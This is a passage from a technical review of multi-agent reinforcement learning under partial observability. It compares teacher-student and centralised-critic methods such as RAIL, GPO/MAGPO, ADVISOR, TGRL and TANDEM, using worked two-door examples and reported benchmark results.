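Agents can also avoid needing information by settling on a convention. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, demonstrated this with a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' choices. The team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Normally, each agent sees its two neighbours' previous actions, but some teams were "blind" and received no observations, not even the timestep.

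| Policy | Return with original teammates | Return after replacing two teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Memoryless, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the others because teammates that train together can learn to act in predictable patterns. With new teammates that followed their own fixed cycles, every type of team lost roughly half its return. When agents trained with such teammates from the start, with each cycle beginning at a random point, recurrent policies learned to predict the teammates' actions, while memoryless policies did worse and blind ones failed.

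A convention is a legitimate solution for a team that will always work together, although Tessera and colleagues treat easy conventions as a fault in the benchmark. The drop in performance with new partners is a separate problem from missing state information. But a task with an easy convention can't show whether training has taught agents to use their observations. They also found similar weaknesses in established benchmarks. Memoryless policies matched recurrent ones in Hanabi and beat them in MaBrax, where even blind agents made some progress on several robots. Recurrent policies had a large advantage on SMACv2-style maps. All these agents used IPPO, so the study did not test centralised critics.

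### What a decisive test would compare

Equal scores on tasks like these are weak evidence that CTDE is safe, because a flawed training method and a sound one would often score the same. A decisive test would compare policies of the same kind trained with and without the global state, and with and without memory, by measuring their return after every central component is removed. The table applies this test to the two doors, assuming that they close again after a peek and that training without the state finds the best policy.

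| Information when acting | Training | Prize on a random side | Prize always on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global state | With the state | 1 | 1 |
| Own history | Without the state | 0.9 | 1 |
| Own history | Copying a state-seeing teacher | 0 | 1 |
| Latest observation | Without the state | 0 | 1 |

When the prize is on a random side, the first two rows show that the hidden information is worth 0.1. The drop from 0.9 to 0 between the second and third rows is the training failure, and the last row shows that the task requires memory. When the prize is always on the left, all four policies score 1, so the test can't distinguish the training methods.

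In a larger task, training without the state may not find the best local policy. A method that uses the state could then score higher because it learns faster, even if it also teaches agents some bad behavior. Lyu and colleagues compared a state-based critic with a history-state critic, which helps to separate these effects. Both critics use the state, so if agents trained with the history-state critic do better, bias in the state-based critic is a likely cause.

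The recurrent and memoryless policies must also be alike in other respects. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) reports that on simulated movement tasks, recurrent agents that saw part of the state often outperformed memoryless agents that saw all of it. A recurrent network can therefore help for reasons other than recovering hidden information. To check for this, researchers should also train a recurrent policy on the full state and give the memoryless policy the timestep, so that the recurrent policy doesn't do better merely by keeping track of time. The paper also found that results changed with network width and the number of simulations run in parallel, so these need to match too.

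The game Battleship illustrates a fair upper limit on performance. An agent that sees only whether its last shot hit should aim to match one that sees a complete record of past shots, but it can't be expected to match one that sees the ships.

Removing the central components means removing the critic, any teacher, any channel that pools observations, and any list of legal actions that the simulator computes from hidden information. The 2026 audit compared centralised critics with local ones and recurrent policies with memoryless ones, but it did not include a policy that received the global state when acting. AgentMixer's SMACv2 comparison included such a policy but did not test the effect of memory.

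## Can a teacher be held to behaviour its student can copy?

Several recent methods hold a teacher to behaviour its student can copy, at least in simulation, but the constraint removes part of the reason for having a teacher. In the two-door example, a teacher worth copying would have to peek first and give up 0.1. LEAD changed its driving expert by hand to make it easier to copy, and training a teacher with noisy motors can have a similar effect. Both approaches depend on someone choosing the right restriction in advance.

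The methods below constrain the teacher, during its training, to behaviour the student can copy. Student-Informed Teacher Training lowers the teacher's reward when the student can't predict its actions. RAIL hides from the teacher whatever the student can't observe. Guided Policy Optimization and its team version, MAGPO, repeatedly pull the teacher's policy back to the student's.

### Penalising actions the student cannot predict

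Messikommer and colleagues train the teacher and student together, and change the teacher's reward at each step to

r′ = r − λ₁ KL(π_T ‖ π_S).

Here r is the task reward, π_T and π_S are the action probabilities of the teacher and student, and λ₁ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty comes from the bound on small imitation errors described earlier. Ordinary imitation reduces the divergence by changing only the student, while this method also changes the teacher.

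In the two-door example, a teacher that opens the correct door at once earns 1. Its student can do no better than a 50/50 guess, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the teacher's modified reward is 1 − 0.69λ₁. A teacher that peeks first earns 0.9, with no penalty once the student has learned to copy it. Peeking is better for the teacher only if λ₁ is above about 0.144. If every reward in the task were ten times larger, the threshold would be 1.44. The right weight depends on the scale of the rewards and on how much reward the teacher gives up by acting in a way the student can copy, which an engineer usually doesn't know. Messikommer and colleagues used a weight of 1.9 in a maze and 0.05 for opening a drawer.

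The penalty discourages the teacher from entering situations where the student will later act differently from it. A second term, λ₂ KL(π_T ‖ π_S), goes directly into the teacher's training loss and moves the teacher's action probabilities towards the student's in the situations the teacher reaches.

Computing these terms requires the student's action at every step. The student acts from camera images, which are slow to render, so a third network learns to predict the student's actions from the teacher's observations. In the drawer task, only 128 of the 4,096 parallel simulations rendered images. All three networks share their final layers, which turn internal features into actions.

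The intended effect is clearest in the maze, where a safe path winds through lava but the student can't tell the two apart. A teacher trained without the penalty walked through the maze, and students that copied it failed. With the penalty, the teacher walked round the outside of it, and its student reached the goal in every test run.

The other two tasks were the quadrotor and drawer tasks, on which cloning and DAgger had done poorly. The table shows the students' success rates and how much they varied between training runs.

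| Training method | Quadrotor | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 8% ± 3 | 34% ± 31 |
| Shared final layers, teacher unconstrained | 38% ± 11 | 61% ± 18 |
| Shared final layers, teacher constrained | 46% ± 4 | 88% ± 7 |

Most of the quadrotor's improvement over DAgger came without any constraint on the teacher. The constraint added 8 points, which could be chance with only three runs. But it did make the student point its camera closer to the direction of flight, reducing the average angle between them from 63 to 32 degrees. In the drawer task the constraint added 27 points, and the arm learned to approach without blocking the camera's view of the handle.

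Removing the penalty from the reward lowered success on the drawer task from 88% to 74%. Removing the term in the training loss lowered it to 47%, with a spread of 37 points. Pulling the teacher's actions directly towards the student's seems to have mattered more than modifying the reward. Four values of λ₁ between 0.025 and 0.1 gave success rates from 77% to 95%, so the weight did not have to be exact for the method to work on this task.

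### Hiding what the student cannot see

A penalty discourages the teacher from using its private information but leaves that information available. RAIL, which Mammadov and colleagues developed, tries to remove the information before the teacher chooses an action. One encoder turns the teacher's observation into a list of numbers, u, and another turns the student's observation into a list of the same length, v. A single policy learns from u during training and receives v at deployment. If u and v are the same, the policy acts the same way.

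Three losses train the encoders. The contrastive loss takes N moments from the teacher's recordings and, for each u, asks which v came from the same moment:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/κ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/κ) ].

The dot product measures similarity, and κ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The full loss also includes the reverse task of finding the u for each v. The agent's position helps with this matching, because both encoders can extract it. The prize's side doesn't help, because the student's view of two closed doors is the same either way. If u changed with the prize's side, it would match v less well.

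An earlier version of *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) bases this argument on the assumption that each observation consists of a common part and a private part, and that the two private parts are independent given the common part. Prior theory shows that a contrastive loss can recover the common part under this assumption.

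The contrastive loss alone doesn't make u and v equal, because it requires only that the right pair be more similar than the wrong ones. Suppose every right pair has similarity 0.8 and every wrong pair 0.2. With κ = 0.05, RAIL's starting value, and 512 moments, the loss is only about 0.003. But a similarity of 0.8 means that u and v point 37 degrees apart, and a policy trained on u may act quite differently when it receives v. The alignment loss brings u and v together by rewarding similarity within each pair, regardless of the other pairs.

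Training the encoders and the policy at the same time can undo what the policy has learned, because each change to the encoders gives the policy different inputs for the same situation. To limit this, the stability loss compares the policy's outputs before and after each round of encoder training and penalizes differences.

RAIL trains its encoders without using the reward. It first updates the encoders with the policy frozen, then updates the policy by reinforcement learning with the encoders frozen. If the reward could also adjust the encoders, they would learn to pass on the prize's location, because this would raise the teacher's reward at the two doors from 0.9 to 1. The student's encoder couldn't supply this information, so the policy would fail at deployment. Without that adjustment, the policy can't distinguish the two states before a peek, so the best it can learn is to peek.

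### What RAIL achieved on four tasks

Mammadov and colleagues tested RAIL on four simulated tasks:

- In Corners, the goal is in one of the four corners of a grid, and only the teacher knows which.
- In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a grid of random obstacles. The teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells, but the student sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to see the others.
- In CollectHealth, the agent collects five boxes in a room. The teacher receives their positions, and the student receives its last five camera images.
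- In QuarterCheetah, a two-legged robot runs as fast as it can. The teacher receives the positions and speeds of its joints, and the student receives only the right half of the last four images.

The table shows the students' average results over five training runs. QuarterCheetah is scored by total reward and the others by success rate, which for CollectHealth is the share of boxes collected.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
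|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| Penalty method | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
| RAIL with reward gradients reaching the encoders | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 1,899 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

The penalty method here comes from Messikommer and colleagues, with the penalty's weight tuned by a search on each task. It clearly beat DAgger on TunnelVision and QuarterCheetah but did much worse on CollectHealth. The penalty also weakened the QuarterCheetah teacher, which scored 963, compared with 2,187 for a teacher trained without it. The earlier version of the RAIL work reported similar success rates for the penalty method's students, 0.72 on TunnelVision and 0.51 on CollectHealth.

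As predicted, letting reward gradients through lowered the student's success rate on TunnelVision from 100% to 18%, even though the teacher still succeeded 99% of the time. In the same environment, removing the alignment loss lowered the student's success rate to 66%, and removing the stability loss lowered the teacher's to 55%.

To check that hidden information caused the other methods to fail, Mammadov and colleagues repeated the experiments with matched information. In the first three tasks they gave the students the teacher's observations, and every imitation method then reached a success rate of 1.00. In QuarterCheetah they gave the students whole images instead of half of each image. The cloned student's score rose from −268 to 2,113, close to its teacher's 2,187. QuarterCheetah is the better test because the students still had to learn from images. In CollectHealth, the students received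 13 numbers instead of images, which made their observations easier to interpret as well as supplying the missing information.

Mammadov and colleagues also tested the encoder directly in Corners, by training small networks to predict the goal corner and the agent's position from the teacher's encoded observations. The networks predicted the goal corner correctly 25.4% of the time at the start of an episode, about the 25% expected by chance, and the agent's position every time. So the encoder had removed the goal's location in this task. Mammadov and colleagues don't prove that it always will, or that a student can carry out every policy RAIL learns.

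RAIL's teacher and student had the same success rate in Corners, but the missing information still slows an agent down. An agent that knows the goal needs 4 moves to reach it from the centre of the 9 × 9 grid. One that doesn't know can visit the corners in turn, reaching them after 4, 12, 20 and 28 moves, or 16 on average. Both succeed because an episode allows 60 moves. The constrained teacher also has to search, so it matches its student.

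### Pulling the teacher back to the student

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, constrain the teacher by limiting how far it can move ahead of the student. They call the teacher the guider and the student the learner. Their method, GPO, repeats four steps:

1. The guider acts in the simulator to collect data.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the guider, which can use privileged information.
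3. The learner trains to imitate the improved guider.
4. The guider goes back to the learner's policy, acting the same way in every state that looks the same to the learner.

The last step, called backtracking, prevents the guider from drifting towards behaviour that the learner can't copy. To see how, suppose the learner at the two doors chooses left, right and peek with equal probability, and already opens the correct door after a peek. In its ideal form, the guider's update multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's value and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When the prize is on the left, the values are 1 for left, −1 for right and 0.9 for peeking. With η = 0.1, the guider's new probabilities are:

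| Prize location | Left | Right | Peek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 35.6% | 29.1% | 35.2% |
| Right | 29.1% | 35.6% | 35.2% |
| Average, which the learner copies | 32.4% | 32.4% | 35.2% |

In each state, the guider is still most likely to open the correct door. But the learner copies the average of the guider's behaviour across the two states, and in that average peeking is the most likely action. Backtracking gives the guider this average in both states, and the next round raises the probability of peeking again. Without backtracking, the guider would eventually open the correct door every time, and the learner would end up guessing. A small step works because its size reflects how valuable each action is, which a fully trained teacher's choices do not.

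Li and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the learner's policy changes exactly as it would if reinforcement learning had trained it directly. This removes the imitation gap, but also means any advantage over direct training has to be practical. The guider's updates may be less noisy because it has better information, it may collect more useful data, and the learner has the easier job of imitation.

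Full backtracking would waste some of the guider's progress, so in practice GPO allows a small difference between the two policies. It also usually trains the learner directly on the reward, alongside imitation.

### Guiding a whole team

MAGPO, the team version that Li and colleagues developed, uses the same four steps with a guider that chooses the agents' actions one after another:

μ(**a** | s) = μ₁(a₁ | s) × μ₂(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × μₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

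A guider that picks numbers in sequence can solve the sum-to-ten task by choosing the last number to fit the others. The learners, however, choose their numbers independently, and backtracking keeps returning the guider to policies that they can carry out separately.

Li and colleagues proved that the learners' expected reward never falls from one round to the next. The guider's ideal update is μ̂ ∝ π_old × exp(ηQ), and the learners choose the separate policies π_new that have the lowest divergence from it. Since they could have kept π_old, the new divergence can't be higher than the old one. Substituting the formula for μ̂ gives

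η × (E_new[Q] − E_old[Q]) ≥ KL(π_new ‖ π_old) ≥ 0,

where E_new and E_old are averages over the actions that the new and old policies choose. The new actions are therefore at least as good on average in every state, and a standard result turns this into an improvement over whole episodes.

The proof assumes that every learner sees the full state and can adjust its behaviour in each state separately. With partial observability, any change applies to all the states a learner can't tell apart, and may help in some and hurt in others. A change that helps on average under the old policy could hurt on average under the new one, because the new policy reaches those states in different proportions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a team will find the best policy. In the Climb Game, a team can keep earning 5 forever and never find the pair of actions worth 11, and the theorem still holds.

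The practical version departs from the theorem in other ways too. It uses approximate updates and replaces full backtracking with a limit, δ, on how far the guider can move from each learner:

1/δ < μᵢ / πᵢ < δ.

The update stops if the reward would push an action's probability beyond the limit, and an extra loss pulls the guider back towards the learner if the probability is already outside it. In the sum-to-ten task, suppose the third learner chooses 3 half the time. An unrestricted guider that knows the other numbers would choose 3 always or never. With δ = 1.2, it should choose 3 no more than about 60% of the time, so it can't come to depend on information the third learner lacks.

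A smaller δ makes the guider easier to copy but gives it less freedom to explore. Li and colleagues found that a smaller δ worked better in a five-agent task similar to the sum-to-ten game, but that a small δ slowed learning in a warehouse task.

### How MAGPO performed on 43 tasks

Li and colleagues compared MAGPO with three methods that produce separate agents. MAPPO and HAPPO use centralised critics, and CTDS trains students to copy an unconstrained joint teacher. They also compared it with MAT and Sable, which use centralised execution. Across 43 tasks, with ten training runs each, MAGPO beat all three methods with separate agents on 32 and had the best result overall on 20.

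These counts don't show the size of the differences. On four of the seven tasks in which agents gather food together, every method scored at least 0.99. Elsewhere the results varied widely, as these examples show:

| Task | MAGPO | MAPPO | CTDS | Sable (centralised execution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents choosing numbers with a given total | 157.6 | 142.5 | 19.6 | 48.4 |
| Warehouse with four robots (tiny-4ag) | 31.0 | 26.3 | 14.4 | 43.6 |
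| StarCraft-style battle, 10m_vs_11m | 98% | 39% | 80% | 83% |
| StarCraft-style battle, SMACv2 with ten units | 76% | 76% | 65% | 65% |

MAGPO and CTDS both used Sable's design for their joint policies, so comparing them shows the combined effect of MAGPO's constraints and its extra training on the reward. CTDS performed far worse than MAGPO in the number task and the warehouse. Li and colleagues added the same reward training to CTDS and found little benefit, which suggests that the constraints caused much of the difference.

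In the warehouse, Sable's centrally controlled robots still did much better than MAGPO's separate ones. MAGPO's results also depended on the guider's design. When Li and colleagues used MAT as the guider instead of Sable, MAGPO's performance fell on a task where MAT was weak and rose on one where it was strong.

In all of these experiments, MAGPO's guider received the combined observations of all the agents, not the global state. The results are therefore good evidence that a constraint can help separate agents learn from a joint policy, but the experiments didn't test a guider with information that no agent had observed.

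### When is a constrained teacher better than direct training?

If the student can learn the task by itself, a constrained teacher may add work without improving the result. Reinforcement learning without a teacher solved Corners and TunnelVision as reliably as RAIL, and it did better than the penalty method's students on all four tasks in that study. Messikommer and colleagues did not compare their method with reinforcement learning from images alone, so their results don't show whether the quadrotor and drawer students needed a teacher.

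RAIL had an advantage on the tasks with images. In CollectHealth, it collected 98% of the boxes, compared with 78% for direct training. This fits the method's design, which makes learning from images simpler because the encoders can use the teacher's compact observations as a guide to what matters in each picture. However, the policy and critic both receive only the shared encoding, so private information doesn't help them work out where to search. This suggests that RAIL would help little when the hard part is discovering which information to gather.

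RAIL's lead on QuarterCheetah is harder to interpret because the methods used different learning rates. Direct training was unstable at the usual rate, so Mammadov and colleagues trained both it and the unconstrained teacher at a rate 15 times smaller. RAIL kept the usual rate, and its constrained teacher scored 2,628, compared with 2,187 for the unconstrained teacher, which had unrestricted access to the same information. Information can't explain that difference, so some of RAIL's advantage over direct training may also come from the learning rate or from more stable training.

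Li and colleagues made a more demanding comparison by testing GPO against direct training with a critic that sees the privileged information. On 28 simulated movement tasks with hidden velocities and varying sensor noise, GPO generally did better than direct training, but a version whose learner trained only by imitation generally did worse. On one task, a version of GPO without imitation still beat direct training, which suggests that the guider's better data was part of the benefit.

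Imitation was more useful on 15 memory tasks, where the guider saw facts that the learner had already observed and needed to remember. In one of these tasks, GPO beat the privileged critic even when its learner trained only by imitation. A learner with perfect memory would have no imitation gap in these tasks, so the guider could safely move further from the learner. This failed on the hard version of a counting task, where the memory network could not remember enough. Both forms of GPO did worse than direct training there, and letting the guider move further from the learner made performance worse.

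The methods also differ in what they cost:

- RAIL needs the teacher's and student's observations of the same moment, and it collects such pairs throughout training. The penalty method needs images for only some of the simulations.
- GPO ran about 10 to 20% slower than direct training with a privileged critic, so its computing cost is modest.
- MAGPO's settings came from a search of 40 trials on each task. Someone with a single new task would face a similar search, or would have to accept settings that may not suit it.

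Reusing the encoders on later tasks can offset some of the extra work RAIL requires. In a variant of CollectHealth, Mammadov and colleagues trained RAIL to collect medical kits, froze the encoders, and then trained a new policy to collect rubber ducks using only the teacher's observations. The student collected 83% of the ducks, compared with 84% when RAIL trained on that task from the start and 81% with direct training. An engineer with several tasks in the same surroundings could therefore render images for the first task only.

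Language models are a promising case, because a student can often work out for itself what the teacher has been told. Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, asked which teacher would move a student in the same direction as its own reward. One that always does is

π_T(a | s, c) ∝ π_S(a | s) × exp(A(s, a)/β),

where c is the teacher's private hint, β controls how far the teacher may move from the student, and A is how much better than average an action is when the student continues from there. This is the same kind of step that GPO's guider takes. An action that pays off only for someone with the hint gets no credit, because the student has to finish the job.

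The student's A is hard to estimate, so Ardywibowo and colleagues' method, JOLT, trains the teacher on its own rewards with a penalty for moving away from the student. One network plays both roles, so each update to the teacher also changes the student. They point out that the guarantee doesn't cover this joint training. On a set of mathematics problems, JOLT still matched the accuracy of GRPO, a standard form of direct reinforcement learning, while generating 13 times fewer tokens (words or word fragments) during training. When the student also learned from its own rewards, its accuracy was 4.2 percentage points above GRPO's. The gain was 9.9 points on AppWorld, a test of multi-step tool use, where direct training gets a reward only at the end of a long attempt.

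## Can a learner use global guidance without depending on it?

A learner can benefit from guidance based on the global state without copying all of it, but the training method needs a way to detect when the guidance is misleading. Constrained teachers avoid this problem by changing the guidance. The alternative is to keep the teacher or critic unchanged and adjust how closely the learner follows it.

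The simplest approach is a fixed schedule, in which the student mostly imitates the teacher at first and reward gradually takes over. Suppose the student at the two doors maximises its average reward minus c times the imitation loss. If it peeks with probability p, otherwise guesses, and always opens the correct door after a peek, it maximises (apart from a constant)

0.9p + c ln(1 − p).

The best choice is p = 1 − c/0.9, or p = 0 if c is above 0.9. When the weight c is 1, the student never peeks. It peeks half the time when c is 0.45 and 90% of the time when c is 0.09. Lowering c to zero eventually gives the student the right objective, but by then it may have almost stopped peeking, and reward can't reinforce an action the student never tries. The problem is worse with the poisoned doors, because after a period of imitation the student has to unlearn opening them without a code and then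 find the ten-digit code by chance.

### Following the teacher only where copying works

ADVISOR, which Weihs and colleagues presented in 2021, sets the weight separately for each situation. Its loss is

L = E[w(s) × (imitation loss) + (1 − w(s)) × (reinforcement learning loss)],

with w(s) = exp(−α KL(τ ‖ q)).

Here τ is the teacher's policy and q is an auxiliary imitator, an extra output of the student's network that is trained only to copy the teacher, using the student's observations. The weight w is close to 1 where the imitator matches the teacher, so the student imitates the teacher there, and small where it can't, so the student learns mainly from reward. The constant α controls how quickly w falls as the match worsens.

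At the two closed doors, the auxiliary imitator learns to guess, so the divergence is ln 2 and w = 2^(−α). After a peek it can copy the teacher exactly, so w = 1. With α = 4, the weight at the closed doors is 1/16, and the best policy under this loss peeks about 93% of the time. With α = 2 it peeks 63% of the time, and with α = 1 it never peeks. ADVISOR reduces imitation in the right place, but α still has to be large enough for the best policy to peek.

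On the poisoned doors, ADVISOR scored 1, the maximum, while the next-best combination of imitation and reinforcement learning scored −0.17. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, so the teacher must have helped ADVISOR, presumably by supplying the digits once the student had chosen the door with the code.

Later comparisons found two weaknesses. One appears when the two doors stand at the end of a corridor and the student can learn where the prize is only by pressing a button at the entrance. The teacher walks past the button in every episode. The auxiliary imitator copies this perfectly, so w = 1 and the student walks past too. The weight falls only at the doors, when it is too late to press the button. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested a maze of this kind in *TGRL* and found that a version of ADVISOR did no better than pure imitation.

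The other weakness is that ADVISOR can end up ignoring the teacher. Li and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. It did well with full observations, but with partial observations the imitator couldn't match the teacher, and ADVISOR performed like ordinary reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) adds that the weights aren't useful until the auxiliary imitator has learned to copy the teacher.

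TGRL, a method by Shenfeld and colleagues, adjusts the teacher's weight based on how imitation affects reward. It trains one policy on reward and imitation together and another on reward alone. If the first policy gets more reward, TGRL raises the teacher's weight, and if it gets less, TGRL lowers the weight. Because the comparison covers whole episodes, it can capture the reward lost by walking past the button. TGRL solved the maze in every test.

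In a harder task, a robot hand had to turn a pen using only touch, while the teacher knew the pen's position and speed. The teacher succeeded 78% of the time, TGRL 73%, a student that imitated the teacher 54%, and reinforcement learning alone 47%. The teacher's weight in TGRL started high and fell during training, and runs with a constant weight ended with lower scores. TGRL requires training a second policy, and the comparison with it means little unless that policy learns something useful from reward.

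### Learning the teacher's goal instead of its actions

Vuorio and colleagues consider a case where the student has demonstrations and a simulator but no reward. Their method first infers which rewards would explain the teacher's behaviour. It then plans a policy for an agent that doesn't know what the teacher knew, so the student can pursue the teacher's goal by other means.

Demonstrations can't show the reward for an action that the teacher never takes, so the engineer supplies a prior belief about the value of exploring, expressed as a multiple k of the highest reward. In the tiger problem, rewards range from −100 to 10, so k can range from −10 to 1. If listening once reveals where the tiger is and the inferred rewards are correct, guessing is worth −45 and listening first is worth 10 + 10k. Listening first is therefore better whenever k is above −5.5. The true reward for listening is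 −1, or k = −0.1, which leaves a wide margin for error.

With noisy hearing, k also affects how long the agent listens. In experiments, agents with lower values of k listened less and found the treasure less often. At k = 1, listening was as attractive as the treasure, and the agent never opened a door.

The method must also allow for what each demonstrator knew. In one test, the experts usually took a poor route, but only because a better one was unavailable. An inference method that ignored what they knew learned the wrong rewards and produced a worse policy.

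This approach can teach a student to gather information without observing a reward, but someone has to specify which exploratory actions are safe and roughly how large a penalty each carries. Vuorio and colleagues tested it in small worlds and gave the agent the exact rule for updating its beliefs, so the experiments don't show how well it would work on a robot that had to learn that rule.

### One critic with two views

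TANDEM applies the idea of selective guidance to a critic. Saleh Abadi and colleagues train one critic network and evaluate it on two inputs. The global read, V_G, uses the whole state. The local read, V_L, hides the parts of the state that a given agent can't currently observe. Both learn to predict the same target, y, an estimate of future reward based on actual rewards and the global read:

loss = (V_G − y)² + (V_L − y)².

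A value estimate based only on local observations can't distinguish states that look the same to the agent, so it learns their average value. Suppose an agent is searching for targets, and half the time there is one just beyond the range of its sensors. If the average return is 8 when the target is there and 2 when it isn't, an estimate based on the global state learns both values, while the local estimate learns 5.

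Each read gives its own advantage, A_G or A_L, and a gate, χ, mixes them:

χ = tanh(max(0, −A_G × A_L) / M)

A = χ A_G + (1 − χ) A_L.

M is the median absolute deviation of the products A_G × A_L in the current batch, a measure of how widely they vary. If both advantages have the same sign, χ is 0 and the agent learns from the local advantage alone. If the signs differ, the gate brings back the global advantage, with more weight the larger the disagreement.

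Suppose the hidden target is present and the agent's return is 9. Then A_G = 9 − 8 = 1 and A_L = 9 − 5 = 4. The signs agree, so the update uses 4. If the return is 6, A_G = −2 and A_L = 1. With M = 2, the gate is tanh(1) = 0.76, and the update uses 0.76 × (−2) + 0.24 × 1 = −1.28. A_L alone would have reinforced an action that made poor use of a good opportunity, but the combined update discourages it.

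Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested TANDEM in three domains, each with two partially observed setups and a control that removed the information gap or most of it:

- In discovery, three or four agents search for targets with short-range sensors. The control gives them sensors that cover the whole arena.
- In sampling, three agents collect value from an unknown field while noise distorts their observations. The control removes the noise and shows them the field nearby.
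- In wildfire, three firefighters work on a 3 × 3 grid. Fires start and spread, and firefighters leave when they run out of suppressant and return after refilling. The agents can't see one another's supplies. The control removes these changes and the hidden information.

The six baselines were MAPPO, COMA, QMIX, VDN, MADDPG and MAVEN, a relative of QMIX designed to explore more widely. The table shows average returns in 100 unseen worlds and includes two variants of TANDEM, one with the gate fixed open and one with it fixed closed. An asterisk marks a variant that differed significantly from TANDEM.

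| Setup | Best baseline | TANDEM | Global advantage only | Local advantage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, 3 agents | 2.63 | 3.70 | 4.12 | 3.81 |
| Discovery, 4 agents | 5.48 | 6.91 | 9.10* | 7.14 |
| Discovery control | 5.99 | 6.29 | 6.67 | 6.72 |
| Sampling, less noise | 37.42 | 38.87 | 40.21 | 40.32 |
| Sampling, more noise | 31.68 | 37.79 | 36.92 | 36.71 |
| Sampling control | 39.19 | 41.16 | 41.16 | 41.16 |
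| Wildfire, slower spread | 284.5 | 290.1 | 288.0 | 272.6* |
| Wildfire, faster spread | 315.3 | 306.6 | 298.0 | 309.8 |
| Wildfire control | 42.40 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 |

TANDEM beat the best baseline in eight of the nine setups, and in five it beat all six baselines significantly. Its lead over the best baseline was 41% in the smaller discovery task, 19% in the noisier sampling task and 2% in the slower wildfire. However, each result comes from a single trained policy, with the same random seed for every method. The significance tests compare those policies across many worlds, so they don't show whether the same method would win again after retraining.

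### Do policies come to rely on a centralised critic?

Saleh Abadi and colleagues argue that policies rely too much on a centralised critic, and that training performance therefore overstates how well they will do without it. But the policies never receive the critic's output, so over-reliance on it cannot explain a lower score in evaluation.

In the wildfire results with slower spread, for example, QMIX averaged 29 during training and −60 in evaluation, the score for never putting out a fire. At the end of training, QMIX was still choosing random actions more than half the time, whereas in evaluation it always took its highest-valued action. That change can cause a large drop in score even if the agents lose no information.

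The critic could still train the wrong policy. A critic that takes both the histories and the state as input leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a result of this kind when it adds the global state to its critic. TANDEM's global read uses only the state, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

Even so, the bias may be small in these experiments. The earlier calculation at the two doors gave peeking an advantage of −0.1 because it covered only one step. TANDEM also adds 95% of the next step's advantage. For an agent that rarely peeks but acts correctly when it does, the critic's value is near 0, so the next step's advantage is about 1. Ignoring discounting, peeking then gets −0.1 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.85, so the state-only critic would now favour it.

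TANDEM's gate can introduce a bias of its own. Subtracting a prediction from the return doesn't bias the average update if the prediction is fixed before the agent acts. But the gate mixes the two predictions after the outcome is known, so it doesn't meet this condition. Saleh Abadi and colleagues' proof that the gate adds no bias covers only the case where the two advantages never have opposite signs.

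The variants with a fixed gate provide the most relevant comparison because they use the same networks as TANDEM. If constant global guidance were harmful, the variant that always uses the global advantage should do worse once the critic is removed. It was never significantly worse than TANDEM, and in the larger discovery task it scored 9.10 against TANDEM's 6.91. Fixing the gate caused a significant loss only in the slower wildfire, where using the local advantage alone lowered the return from 290.1 to 272.6. These results are evidence against over-reliance, although they too come from one training run per variant. The local variant also still uses some global information, because its critic learns from the shared target.

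The discovery result may have arisen because TANDEM trained mostly on advantages from the local read, which predicted returns very poorly there. The local read accounted for only 4 to 6% of the variation in returns, compared with about 45% for the global read.

TANDEM's lead over MAPPO is weak evidence that the gate helps, because the two methods use different networks. In the sampling and wildfire controls, the gate stayed closed and every variant of TANDEM scored the same, but TANDEM still beat MAPPO. In both partially observed discovery tasks, even the variant that always used the global advantage beat MAPPO by a wide margin.

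Work on robots also gives little support to the claim. *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training with a local critic never matched training with a global one, and collapsed towards the end. *Decentralized Navigation of a Cable-Towed Load using Quadrupedal Robot Team via MARL* (2025) reports that global information made the critic more accurate and raised the average reward of a two-robot team.

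The closest evidence that a policy can depend on global guidance comes from language models. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gave the critic the reference answers to mathematics problems. The model's score on a separate test rose faster than without the answers but peaked earlier, which the paper attributes to overfitting on a small training set. A privileged critic can evidently make a policy generalise worse, but this doesn't show that the policy needed the critic in order to act.

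### Practising without the teacher's information

In *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2026) let student agents practise while their teacher is still learning. The teacher is a QMIX team whose agents share summaries of everything they have observed. Each student learns to copy its teacher's preferred action using only its own history.

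The students' actions enter training in two places, one of which is data collection. At each step, either the whole teacher team acts or the whole student team does. The probability that the teachers act starts at 100% and falls exponentially, reaching 22% a quarter of the way through training and 1% about three-quarters of the way through.

The student also affects the teacher's learning target. To estimate the value of an action, the teacher needs to assume what the agents will do next. Half the time, the method uses the student's preferred next action instead of the teacher's, so the teacher's values reflect the chance that a less informed agent will have to continue.

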